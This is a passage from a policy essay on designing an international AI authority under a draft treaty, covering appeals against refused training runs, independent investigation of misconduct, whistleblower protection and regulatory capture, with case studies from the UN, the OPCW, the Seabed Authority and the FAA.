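Within two days, the inspectors should explain in writing which rule they applied, what evidence they relied on and what change would satisfy them. Many disputes would end there, because the company could use another technique. If it appealed, the refusal would stay in force, but one member of the appeals panel could order interim measures within three more days. These might allow the company to run existing models on the chips or train without the disputed technique. The panel could also order a supervised test of 10²² FLOP, which is 2% of the full run and would take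 the cluster about 14 hours.

A judge and two AI specialists would hear the case, none of them from South Korea or from the country whose inspectors refused the run. Unlike Interpol's commission, they could examine the technical facts themselves. The World Bank Panel's limits on terms of office and later employment would suit them well, with the employment ban extended to cover AI companies.

Some of the evidence might be secret. Since 1997 Britain has used "special advocates" in certain national security cases, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against it on behalf of the accused. After seeing it, they generally need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under house-arrest-style restrictions must still be told enough about the allegations to give their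 advocate effective instructions. The panel could apply the same rule to the Korean company and refuse to consider any evidence that the authority would not show to the advocate.

In AI cases, explaining a decision can itself be dangerous, which is rarely true in terrorism cases. Telling researchers why a topic is off limits may reveal which experiment to try. When that is a risk, the advocate and the panel should see the full reasoning, and the researcher should get at least a clear description of where the forbidden area begins. This is less than a fair trial would normally require, which is one reason to keep the list of forbidden topics short.

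The panel would have to rule within 30 days of the refusal. If it missed the deadline, the refusal should stand, but the authority should pay for the idle chips from day 31. If the run were approved automatically instead, a government could get a dangerous run approved by leaving the panel without members. The authority should have to pay because it could otherwise keep a run blocked by delaying the ruling.

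A company that wins its appeal should get compensation for the whole delay. In this example, a 30-day delay would cost between $720,000 and $1.1 million, assuming that the chips had no other work. If the authority wrongly refused 20 such runs a year, compensation could reach about $20 million, a large sum for an agency whose budget might resemble the OPCW's €83 million. Inspectors might then approve doubtful runs to save money, so the payments should come from a separate fund. Covering only the cost of idle chips, and not lost profits, would make companies less tempted to propose a run in the hope of a refusal.

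A researcher barred from a topic may face dismissal or prosecution, which are greater concerns than money. The researcher should be able to ask for a ruling before starting the work, and no government should impose a penalty while an appeal is pending. The panel could keep a sealed, dated copy of any unpublished work so that the researcher would get credit if the ban were later lifted. The authority would also have to pay for lawyers for people who can't afford them, and tell people that the panel exists. The World Bank Group Task Force found that most complainants struggle to find the bank's complaints bodies or understand how they work.

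### Could an appeal release a dangerous run?

A refusal stays in force during an appeal. The chips stay idle or do permitted work until the panel has ruled, so filing an appeal creates no extra risk. People who worry about superintelligence may object that every appeal gives a dangerous run another chance to go ahead. That would be true if filing suspended the refusal, because a month is long enough to finish many runs.

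The panel could still reach the wrong decision. Suppose the authority refuses 100 runs, 10 dangerous and 90 harmless, and every developer appeals. If the panel overturns 90% of the mistaken refusals and 5% of the correct ones, it will allow 81 harmless runs and, on average, half a dangerous one, or one dangerous run for every 162 harmless ones. That may be far too many if a single run could cause a catastrophe.

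The risk falls sharply if the panel can only cancel a refusal and send the case to two new inspectors. Suppose that each of them approves 95% of harmless runs and 20% of dangerous ones, and that both must agree. The numbers that finally go ahead are then

81 × 0.95² ≈ 73 harmless runs and 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 dangerous ones,

or one dangerous run for about 3,650 harmless ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a new method that fooled the panel might well fool the inspectors too.

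If cases are sent back to the authority, it could refuse the same run indefinitely. The EU, for example, froze Kadi's money again soon after he won. The treaty could let inspectors refuse a run a second time only on the basis of new evidence, and require the panel to review that refusal within a week. If new evidence turned up after the run had started, the authority could still pause it.

Washington and Beijing might not want outsiders to overrule their inspectors. They would find the panel easier to accept if it could decide only whether inspectors had applied the rules correctly, and left the training thresholds to the agency's council. There is some precedent for the two governments giving up control over a security matter. In 2011 they and the other permanent members of the Security Council gave up the power to block a person's removal from the al-Qaida list on their own. They could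 still have the full Council decide the matter. An AI treaty could include a similar exception, provided that the agency's council had to vote openly and give its reasons.

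## Who investigates misconduct inside the agency?

An appeals panel can overturn a refusal, but it may never learn why the inspectors refused. If an inspector blocked the Korean company's weather model to please an official in their home country, the file would still contain a plausible technical reason. A colleague might notice something odd, but their willingness to report it would depend on knowing whom to tell and expecting to keep their job.

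International agencies usually divide this work among several bodies, none of which the MIRI draft mentions. An external auditor, often the national audit office of a member state, checks the accounts. An internal oversight office, sometimes led by an inspector general, audits operations and investigates staff. An ethics office advises employees and usually handles complaints of retaliation for reporting misconduct. Employees can appeal to a tribunal like the one that ruled for Bustani.

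### Whom the investigators work for

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) has investigated the UN's own staff since 1994. The Secretary-General chooses its head after consulting member states, and the General Assembly must approve the choice. The head serves one non-renewable five-year term, which the Secretary-General can end early only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. OIOS sends its reports to the Secretary-General, who may add comments but must pass them to the Assembly unaltered. These rules prevent the Secretary-General from suppressing an unwelcome report, dismissing the head over it, or using the prospect of a second term to influence the head.

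OIOS still works under the Secretary-General's authority, which leaves other ways to influence it. When Inga-Britt Ahlenius stepped down as its head in 2010, she accused Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, of undermining her independence by blocking her choice of chief investigator. Ban's staff replied that she had broken the hiring rules by not shortlisting any women. The rule was reasonable, but the people enforcing it worked for Ban, whom her investigators might have to question.

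Many agencies protect their investigators less well. The Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates the whole UN system, compared the policies of 28 organisations, including the IAEA but not the OPCW, in *Review of Whistle-Blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018). None met all of the review's standards, and more than half of the heads of oversight had no limit on their terms.

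They also surveyed staff. Of those who replied, 45% said they had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, and 47% of these had reported it. Among people who had reported misconduct or helped with an audit or investigation, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation, and 40% of these had complained about it. The organisations employed more than 150,000 people. If the survey was representative, the number of people who complained of retaliation after reporting misconduct would be about

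150,000 × 0.45 × 0.47 × 0.128 × 0.40 ≈ 1,600.

The offices responsible for such complaints recorded 278 between 2012 and 2016. They sent 62 for investigation and confirmed 20. The real gap between survey responses and recorded complaints is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey and only 18 organisations supplied figures. But many employees took their complaints to a manager instead of the ethics office, so the official numbers must leave out many complaints.

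Reporting a superior was especially risky. In the individual cases that Cronin and Afifi studied, all but one of the people who did so suffered retaliation. Cronin and Afifi asked governing bodies to set up, by 2020, a way of investigating the head of each organisation. The Joint Inspection Unit was still asking for this in a review published that year.

### How UNOPS missed the warnings

UNOPS, a UN agency that manages building projects and purchasing for other bodies, shows what can happen without such a procedure. Between 2018 and 2020 it invested $58.8 million in housing and energy companies linked to a single British businessman. Its deputy head, Vitaly Vanshelboim, had brought in the deals. He was receiving undisclosed benefits from the businessman, including sponsorship for his son's tennis and money for his wife's Mercedes. The UN valued the benefits at no less than $3.1 million.

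In *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), three judges of the United Nations Dispute Tribunal found that Vanshelboim had defrauded the agency. He had admitted the undisclosed dealings but denied responsibility for the losses. The tribunal ordered him to repay $58.8 million, according to ABC News' *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*. In October 2025, the United Nations Appeals Tribunal (2025) referred his appeal to a full bench.

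KPMG's *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022) describes a series of missed warnings.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | An anonymous complaint told OIOS that UNOPS had chosen its partner without competition | OIOS passed it to UNOPS's own investigators, and nobody investigated |
| March 2019 | Internal auditors found suspicious payments under a grant involving the same family | They told the agency's head and Vanshelboim, and UNOPS lent $30 million that month |
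| June 2020 | A second complaint concerned a wind farm in Mexico | Investigators hired an outside firm, then paused its work because a repayment was due |
| July 2020 | External auditors criticised investments made "without any formal governance structure or framework" | UNOPS had made the last payment five months earlier |

OIOS referred the first complaint to UNOPS's own investigators. The complaint mentioned Vanshelboim, one of the agency's top two officials, and the investigators had no authority over either of them. At that point, UNOPS had yet to pay out about $50 million of the $58.8 million.

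Other checks also depended on the people they were meant to check. Everyone on the committee that reviewed the investments reported to Vanshelboim, except Vanshelboim himself and the agency's head, Grete Faremo. According to the tribunal, he "dominated" the committee's meetings and once called a request to explain his choice of projects "borderline humiliating". Faremo appointed the audit committee, which advised her but could not oversee her. In January 2021, after Faremo received complaints about the investigators, they learned that they had to communicate through the agency's lawyers.

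The investigators finished their work in late 2021. The affair became public in 2022, and Faremo resigned that May, saying the failures "occurred on my watch", according to Devex's *Review slams culture of fear, potential fraud, other failings at UNOPS*. The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023.

By November 2024, UNOPS had carried out 36 of the 43 recommendations in a companion review by KPMG, according to its *Comprehensive response plan* (2024). It now has at least two deputy heads, who divide operations and risk management between them, and a procedure for complaints about senior officials. It planned to launch a new system for whistleblowers in January 2025. These are mostly the agency's own assessments, although KPMG checked its progress in late 2023.

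The new rules for investigators that UNOPS issued in August 2022 were less reassuring, because they still had the chief investigator report "independently and exclusively" to the agency's head. The rules did give the chief investigator free access to the governments on UNOPS's board. But an investigator who suspected the head would have to take the case to the board and could expect to keep working for the head afterward.

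### The dispute over Douma

An employee may also think that colleagues have reached the wrong conclusion, without accusing them of breaking any rule. Nearly a quarter of the cases that Cronin and Afifi studied were, or began as, disagreements over policy or procedure. All of those employees suffered severe retaliation, and most of the disputes reached governments or the press. Rules that protect people who report misconduct do little for these employees, because they may have no misconduct to report.

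The OPCW's dispute over Douma began as a technical disagreement. After the attack in April 2018, its fact-finding mission examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof and one in a top-floor bedroom. If they had fallen from a helicopter, the Syrian government was almost certainly responsible, since the rebels had no aircraft. Syria and Russia argued that rebels had put them there to stage an attack. The mission's final report, in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, according to Al-Bab's *Whistleblower versus watchdog* (2019). The mission had no mandate to name the attacker.

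Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped take measurements in Douma, reached a different conclusion. In a paper that appeared online that May, he wrote that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed", quoted in Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019). A second dissenter, known as "Alex", supported the charge that managers had changed a draft report to make the evidence of a chemical attack look stronger. Leaked minutes showed that toxicologists had doubted whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. In a leaked email, a senior official told staff to remove all traces of Henderson's paper from the archive.

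Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said the mission had left the paper out because it "pointed at possible attribution", SABC News reported. This was a weak reason, since the final report included other engineers' views on whether falling cylinders could have caused the damage. However, Arias had the paper sent to the OPCW's attribution team.

He also ordered an inquiry into the leak. Investigators from outside the agency interviewed 29 people, and the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) severely criticized both dissenters, whom it called Inspectors A and B. It found that Inspector A had played only a minor supporting role. After his team leader told him not to contact outsiders, he recruited university professors, let them think the agency had hired them, and gave them a USB drive that contained highly classified files. Inspector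 B had never left the command post in Damascus. He had agreed to the interim report in writing and left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis, but he kept discussing secret material with staff.

The inquiry did not find enough evidence that either man had given the paper to the website. Both refused to cooperate, which weakens their complaint that nobody listened to them. But the inquiry dealt only with confidentiality. The critics objected in *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) that it ignored what the dissenters had said about the evidence. According to a United Nations (2020) record, Henderson told a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that he was not a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

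The attribution team answered the technical points in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. Specialists modelled the impacts and judged that the damage fitted cylinders dropped from the air. The team concluded that one cylinder had burst and quickly filled a building with very concentrated chlorine, which would explain why people collapsed so fast. It also considered whether someone had staged the scene and found no solid evidence of staging.

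Henderson was therefore probably wrong about the cylinders. The later team had far more evidence, including material gathered after he stopped assisting the mission. But it reported almost four years after the mission did, and it worked for the same Director-General, so it was unlikely to win over people who already distrusted the agency. Arias said staff had discussed "diverse views" before the mission finished its report. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* points out that outsiders could not see how the agency had reconciled those views. The OPCW had good reason to keep secrets, since Dutch authorities had caught Russian agents trying to hack its wireless network in 2018.

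### Whom the MIRI draft protects

Article X.2 of the MIRI draft protects people who report hidden chips, secret training runs or false declarations. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or harass them, and must offer them and their families asylum. Any contract that forbids such a report is void. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards don't similarly protect informants from their own governments. They also considered rewards, but thought these might look like paying people to betray their countries.

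The article works much less well if the problem is inside the Technical Body. Suppose an analyst there discovers that the Director-General has been ignoring alarms from one country's data centres. The article probably covers the analyst as an employee, but it protects only reports of treaty violations or of activities that risk human extinction. Ignoring an alarm, or taking a bribe to do so, may not violate the treaty, though an inspector who carries data out of a training facility clearly does violate it.

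Even if the report qualified, it would go through a channel run by the Technical Body. The ban on retaliation applies to governments, so the Director-General could dismiss the analyst without violating it. Because the Technical Body shares what it learns with both council members, a complaint that an American inspector had approved an illegal run would reach the US government.

When American and Chinese officials interview a researcher, the researcher's home government may watch "to ensure no misconduct". This could protect the researcher from bullying, but few people would reveal a secret government project with an official from that government in the room.

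### A stronger oversight office

The treaty could extend Article X.2 to misconduct by anyone who works for the agency or inspects on its behalf, and bind the agency as well as governments. It would also need to provide for an oversight office outside the Director-General's control.

All the parties could elect the head of that office from a shortlist drawn up by national auditors. A single seven-year term would outlast the Director-General's first term. Only an independent panel should be able to dismiss the head, and only for serious misconduct. Giving the office a fixed 2% of the agency's budget would stop a Director-General from underfunding it. With a budget like the OPCW's €83 million, that would be about €1.7 million a year, enough for perhaps ten people. The office should choose its own staff, to prevent another dispute like Ahlenius's.

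The office should send its reports to every party and the Director-General at the same time. That would make the reports hard to suppress, but secrets shared with a hundred governments would leak. To prevent this, only representatives with security clearance, including some from countries without council seats, could read the full version, and the others would receive a summary.

American and Chinese inspectors represent their governments, so an ordinary oversight office could not discipline them. The treaty could let the office question them and bar them from further inspections, while their governments would decide any other punishment. The office would also need authority to address their conflicts of interest with companies.

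An office that receives a complaint should keep responsibility for it until another office with the power to investigate accepts it in writing. This would avoid the mistake the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) made with the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS). Complaints about the head of oversight could go to the external auditor.

Employees who report misconduct need help before they lose their jobs. The treaty could suspend any dismissal for sixty days while the oversight office investigates, and then require the agency to prove that it would have dismissed the person even without the report. Of the 23 UN policies that Cronin and Afifi reviewed, 17 already put the burden of proof on the organisation, though some organisations ignored the rule in practice. An underperforming employee could file a complaint just to gain two months' pay, but that would be a small expense.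 False accusations are more dangerous, because a government could use one to get a troublesome inspector suspended. Sending a second inspector along during the investigation would be safer than suspending the first.

Staff need a separate way to dispute a technical finding without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel reviews it, and the employee can propose one of the members. An AI authority could do the same for anyone who worked on a finding. Three specialists with access to all the evidence would reply within two weeks, and the agency would attach both the dissent and the reply to its finding. At the OPCW, this procedure could have put Henderson's argument and the answer to it side by side in the spring of 2019.

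A guilty state would quote every dissent and might order one of its nationals on the staff to write one. The authority would have to accept this, because a leaked dissent with no reply does more damage. But a dissent should not delay an urgent pause or let its author veto the finding.

### Secrets that employees may not publish

An honest complaint may contain information that would be dangerous if it spread, such as an informant's name, a way to disable the sensors or a method for training powerful models cheaply. Employees should be free to take any of it to the oversight office, regardless of any secrecy agreement they have signed. It is harder to decide what they may do if the office ignores them.

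UN rules protect employees who go outside the organisation only in narrow circumstances, such as when they have reported a serious danger internally and heard nothing for six months. A large cluster could complete several illegal training runs in that time, so two weeks would be more sensible for an AI authority. After that, an employee could go to the representatives with security clearance. Without such a rule, approaching governments might itself count as misconduct. In 2025 the United Nations Appeals Tribunal upheld the dismissal of a pension fund official for several offences, including harassment and efforts to disclose sensitive information and influence member states. Because harassment was among the offences, the case does not show that the UN punishes honest whistleblowers, but it would make a cautious employee hesitate to approach governments.

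If the representatives also failed to act, the treaty could protect an employee who told the public that the agency was ignoring a serious danger. The protection would cover the accusation and enough evidence to make it credible, but an employee who published the training method itself would lose that protection, even if the complaint was true.

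## Could the AI industry capture the agency?

An oversight office can catch an inspector who takes a bribe, because the bribe leaves a financial trail. It would have much more trouble detecting an honest inspector who has gradually come to see AI the way the companies do, though that inspector might also approve a training run that should have been refused.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, above all to keep out competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more stations and so competed with the railways. The standard name for this is now "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in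 *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

### Influence without bribes

Companies know more about their own systems than any inspector does. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* makes this point about finance, where regulators need frequent contact with firms to do their work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies' expertise. For example, a data centre's power sensor might raise an alarm, and the operator might blame a new cooling system. If the inspector checks ten such explanations and finds them all correct, the inspector may accept the eleventh without checking.

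Companies can also influence regulators in a less visible way, which the law professor James Kwak calls "cultural capture". According to ProMarket, Kwak thinks regulators are more likely to agree with people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. AI inspectors would have studied at the same universities as the companies' engineers and would meet them at conferences. They might also consider the engineers more talented than themselves, since the companies can pay for the best. Bank supervisors who identify with the financial sector tend to do their jobs less well, although a strong professional identity of their own reduces the effect.

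The hope of working for an AI company later can influence inspectors even without a job offer, because a reputation for being difficult might keep them from getting an interview.

### Telling capture from consultation

An agency that refused to talk to companies would write bad rules. If a company warns that a proposed sensor will overheat its chips, and the agency's tests confirm this, changing the rule is good regulation even though the company benefits. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer would give companies seats on an international body because governments lack the companies' technical infrastructure, but warns that the leading AI companies might entrench themselves there. Giving companies a right to be heard instead of seats gets the agency most of the same information without letting companies help decide their own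 cases.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets three tests for a claim of capture. First, the critic must explain, in terms others could refute, what the public interest required. Second, the critic must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, the industry must have intended the change and done enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that companies had a motive or that they gained is not enough.

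These tests are hard to pass. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves cannot name an uncontroversial case that meets it. The closest case is the board that regulated American airlines. Stigler noted that it had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Cultural capture is even harder to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that there is almost no data on officials' friendships.

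An AI authority could collect better evidence if it planned to from the start. Its oversight office could take 200 old applications for training runs, put a leading company's name on a random half and an unknown company's name on the rest, and give them to reviewers who had not seen them before. If the reviewers approved 90 of the 100 with the leading company's name and 75 of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. That would show a bias towards big companies, but investigators would need records of meetings, messages and job offers to find out who caused it. The authority would have to keep those records routinely.

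The response to capture should depend on how severe it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong otherwise. They think weak capture is common and that an agency can usually be repaired. An authority that was slightly too lenient with OpenAI but still found hidden clusters would be worth keeping.

### Why AI is exposed

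*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI meets all three. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned of "possible regulatory capture" where AI capacity is concentrated (quoted in Venturini and Meira, *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, 2026).

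Experts are especially scarce. Scher and colleagues think only hundreds of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies are critical to frontier work. They cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The people best able to judge whether a training method is dangerous therefore mostly work for the companies that want to use it.

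Some expertise exists in consulting organisations. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examined 403 of them, with about 3.27 million employees, and estimated that 1,121 of those employees, or one in 2,900, were highly technical machine-learning researchers (80% confidence interval: 252 to 3,165). In a practical trial, five of the eight companies invited to take part earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work. An authority could hire from this pool, but many consultants also have AI companies as clients or want them as clients.

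Governments already struggle to compete for AI researchers. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people get such offers, but an inspectorate would most like to hire those who do.

People also move between the companies and the government bodies that test their models. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either favoured a company while in government, but their moves show how hard it would be to staff an AI agency with people who have no ties to the industry.

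Such ties can also give a government a reason to remove somebody. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, spent less than a week as director of the institute, which is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, and sources told the Washington Post that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked there, according to Сизов's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A small agency that has lost its leaders is poorly placed to resist companies,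 even if a government caused the loss.

Testers also depend on companies for access to models, and the need to keep that access gives them a reason to be tactful in their reports. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024 were voluntary. When METR, an independent testing organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's own answers about how the model was trained, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication.

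The MIRI draft would solve part of this problem, since a developer that withheld its code or data could lose permission to train. But the inspectors would still need help understanding the material. They might use an AI system, and the best systems for analysing code come from the companies under inspection. An inspector who used one company's model to review a competitor's training code would be relying on an interested party, and might also reveal the competitor's secrets to it.

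### The Seabed Authority and its contractors

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its treaty requires it to organise mining for the benefit of humanity and to protect the marine environment. Contractors pay it fees, and it would collect royalties if commercial mining began, so it has a financial interest in the industry's success. A commission of experts reviews applications, mostly in private, and some of its members have worked for organisations that hold exploration contracts.

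The International Seabed Authority reserves part of the seabed for developing countries. In 2022 the New York Times reported that, from 2007, the authority's staff had given data on some of the most valuable reserved areas to executives of what is now The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The firm gained access to reserved areas through partnerships with small Pacific states. The authority and the company denied breaking any rules. Michael Lodge, the authority's head from 2017, appeared in one of the company's promotional videos. In 2023 the German government accused him of taking sides in the negotiations over when mining could start. He denied it.

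Lodge sought a third term in 2024. His own country, Britain, did not nominate him, but Kiribati, which sponsored a mining contractor, did. Kiribati's ambassador suggested that Lodge's rival, the Brazilian oceanographer Leticia Carvalho, withdraw in return for a senior job at the authority. Carvalho refused, and Lodge said he had nothing to do with the offer. In August the member states elected Carvalho by 79 votes to 34.

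The change of leadership did not settle the matter. In March 2025, three months after Carvalho took office, The Metals Company announced that it would ask the United States, instead of the authority, for permission to mine. The United States has never joined the treaty and has its own seabed mining law. President Trump signed an order in April to speed up such permits, and the company applied within days. In July the authority's council asked its expert commission to examine whether contractors were breaching their obligations.

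Member states can therefore correct an agency that seems too close to an industry, but in this case they waited for the head's term to end, and by then a company could turn to another government. An AI company would find that harder under the MIRI draft, which requires members to refuse AI chips to countries outside the treaty, though it could still lobby its own government to leave.

### Boeing's safety checks

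The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its safety checks, because it cannot afford enough engineers of its own. From 2009 Boeing chose the employees who did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA official told the New York Times that by 2018 Boeing was handling 96% of the certification work on its own aircraft.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. After an early safety analysis, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful. Important FAA staff did not learn of the change, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

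Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents doing FAA work said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they feared the consequences of reporting such pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

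| Carpenter and Moss's test | Seabed Authority | FAA and Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the public interest require? | Fair access for developing countries and protection of the sea | Aircraft that meet the safety rules |
| Did policy move towards the industry? | Probably, if the reports about the data are right | Yes, where managers overruled specialists |
| Did the industry cause the move? | The company sought the data, but nobody has proved that it shaped later policy | Boeing pressed for some decisions, but it also withheld facts |

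Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. A company can deceive an agency without capturing it, but delegation to Boeing employees made the deception easier, because those who should have warned the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers.

An AI authority would be tempted to delegate for the same reason as the FAA. According to Сизов, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an independent standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Such a body could recruit good engineers quickly. It could reasonably write testing methods, but the authority should itself decide whether a particular run goes ahead. Where company employees must do some of the checking, the authority should choose them, and only the authority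 should be able to remove them. Congress moved in this direction in 2020, when it gave the FAA a say in whom manufacturers appoint and banned interference with the appointees' work.

### Restrictions that outlast the danger

An agency can also be too slow to lift restrictions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for relaxing a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. But Finke also thinks others might spend money to keep limits in place after AI development has become safe. If the treaty relaxed its limits after a period without accidents, they could even stage an accident.

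Some AI companies might benefit from the treaty's restrictions. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running the models they had before the treaty and, with approval, train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP at a time. A newcomer could use no more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model from scratch. An established company with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore keep selling a product that had used a hundred times the computation legally available to a new competitor for training its own. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips, which would protect today's chip designers from competitors with better designs.

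Costly safety rules often favour large companies, even when the rules are worthwhile. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug trials, which big firms can afford more easily than small innovators (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Large companies can find allies among people who sincerely fear the technology. Economists call this a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, after the two groups that gained when American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales. Such an alliance does not prove that a rule is bad. When large textile firms stopped opposing limits on cotton dust, one economist concluded that they wanted to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the limits survived.

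The agency has its own reasons to be slow to lift restrictions. Suppose a restriction costs the public $1 billion a year in lost benefits, and lifting it creates a yearly risk *p* of an accident that would cost $100 billion. The agency should lift the restriction if *p* is below 1%, because the expected cost of an accident is then less than $1 billion a year. But a Director-General would take the blame for the whole accident and might hear complaints about only a tenth of the lost benefits, since people don't know to complain about a medicine that was never invented. The Director-General would therefore wait until *p* fell below 0.1%.

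If an accident could kill everyone, extra caution is probably right. The bias toward caution does more harm with modest restrictions, such as a refusal to approve a new method for medical models. The authority could counter it by having separate staff publish a yearly report on what each restriction costs and what evidence would justify relaxing it. Companies would supply much of the data on costs, so those staff would need the same protection from industry influence as the inspectors.

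### What the remedies cost

With so few experts available, a remedy that drives many of them away could leave the authority more dependent on the companies than before.

A cooling-off period would stop inspectors from joining a company they had recently inspected. AI methods change so quickly that an engineer might be out of date after two years away from the field, so a long ban would deter the younger specialists whom the authority most needs. A one-year ban, limited to companies whose cases the inspector had handled, would deter fewer of them. The authority could pay former inspectors during that year, which would cost about $2 million annually if 15 left each year on salaries of $130,000. New recruits should also stay off their former employer's cases for a year or two, although the authority would then sometimes have to do without the person who knew the company best.

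Disclosure of interests is less burdensome. Staff could publish their past employers and report any job talks, and the authority could log every meeting with a company. But disclosure does not make a biased inspector impartial, and the social ties Kwak describes would not appear on any form. Shares need a stricter rule, because an inspector whose savings depend on an AI company's success has an obvious conflict of interest. If the authority required staff to sell their shares, it would lose some experienced researchers, especially those who would have to give up shares they had not yet fully earned.

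Public funding would keep the authority's income from depending on the industry's growth, as the Seabed Authority's does. It would also make high salaries harder to afford. Paying 100 specialists $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, a large part of a budget like the OPCW's €83 million. If governments would not pay that much, the authority would have to hire fewer or less experienced people. It could instead charge companies a fixed fee, as long as the fee did not depend on how many runs it approved and no company could withhold it.

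In-house test facilities would do the most to reduce dependence on company data and tools. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work it delegates would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. An AI authority could start much smaller. Renting 1,000 H100s would cost $18 million to $26 million a year at 2025 prices. With those chips, the authority could repeat selected tests and review code using its own copies of AI models, which no company could watch or alter. The specialists who ran the facility would gradually lose touch with how companies train their largest models. Sending them to work at a company for a few months would help, but it would also create the friendships and job prospects that the authority was trying to avoid.

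Rotating reviewers would limit those friendships. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and it has long limited how many years they can stay at one site. Rotation loses knowledge, because an inspector who has watched a data centre for years can spot an unusual pattern that a newcomer would miss. The authority could assign inspectors in pairs and replace the longer-serving member each year, so that nobody stayed longer than two years and the newcomer always had a colleague who knew the site. For the working groups that write technical rules, Bayer suggests rotating seats and open nominations, which would also bring in specialists the big companies had not recommended.

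## Can outsiders check the agency's work?

An authority that recorded its inspectors' meetings, job offers and decisions could look for bias in its own work. Journalists, academics and campaign groups could check the results only if the authority published enough information or if they could gather evidence themselves.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors publish

Every year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement, which groups countries by what inspectors concluded about their nuclear material. A longer report goes only to governments. The OPCW also publishes a summary of its verification work and keeps the full version for its members. It has been more open about Syria, publishing long reports on particular attacks with the sensitive passages removed.

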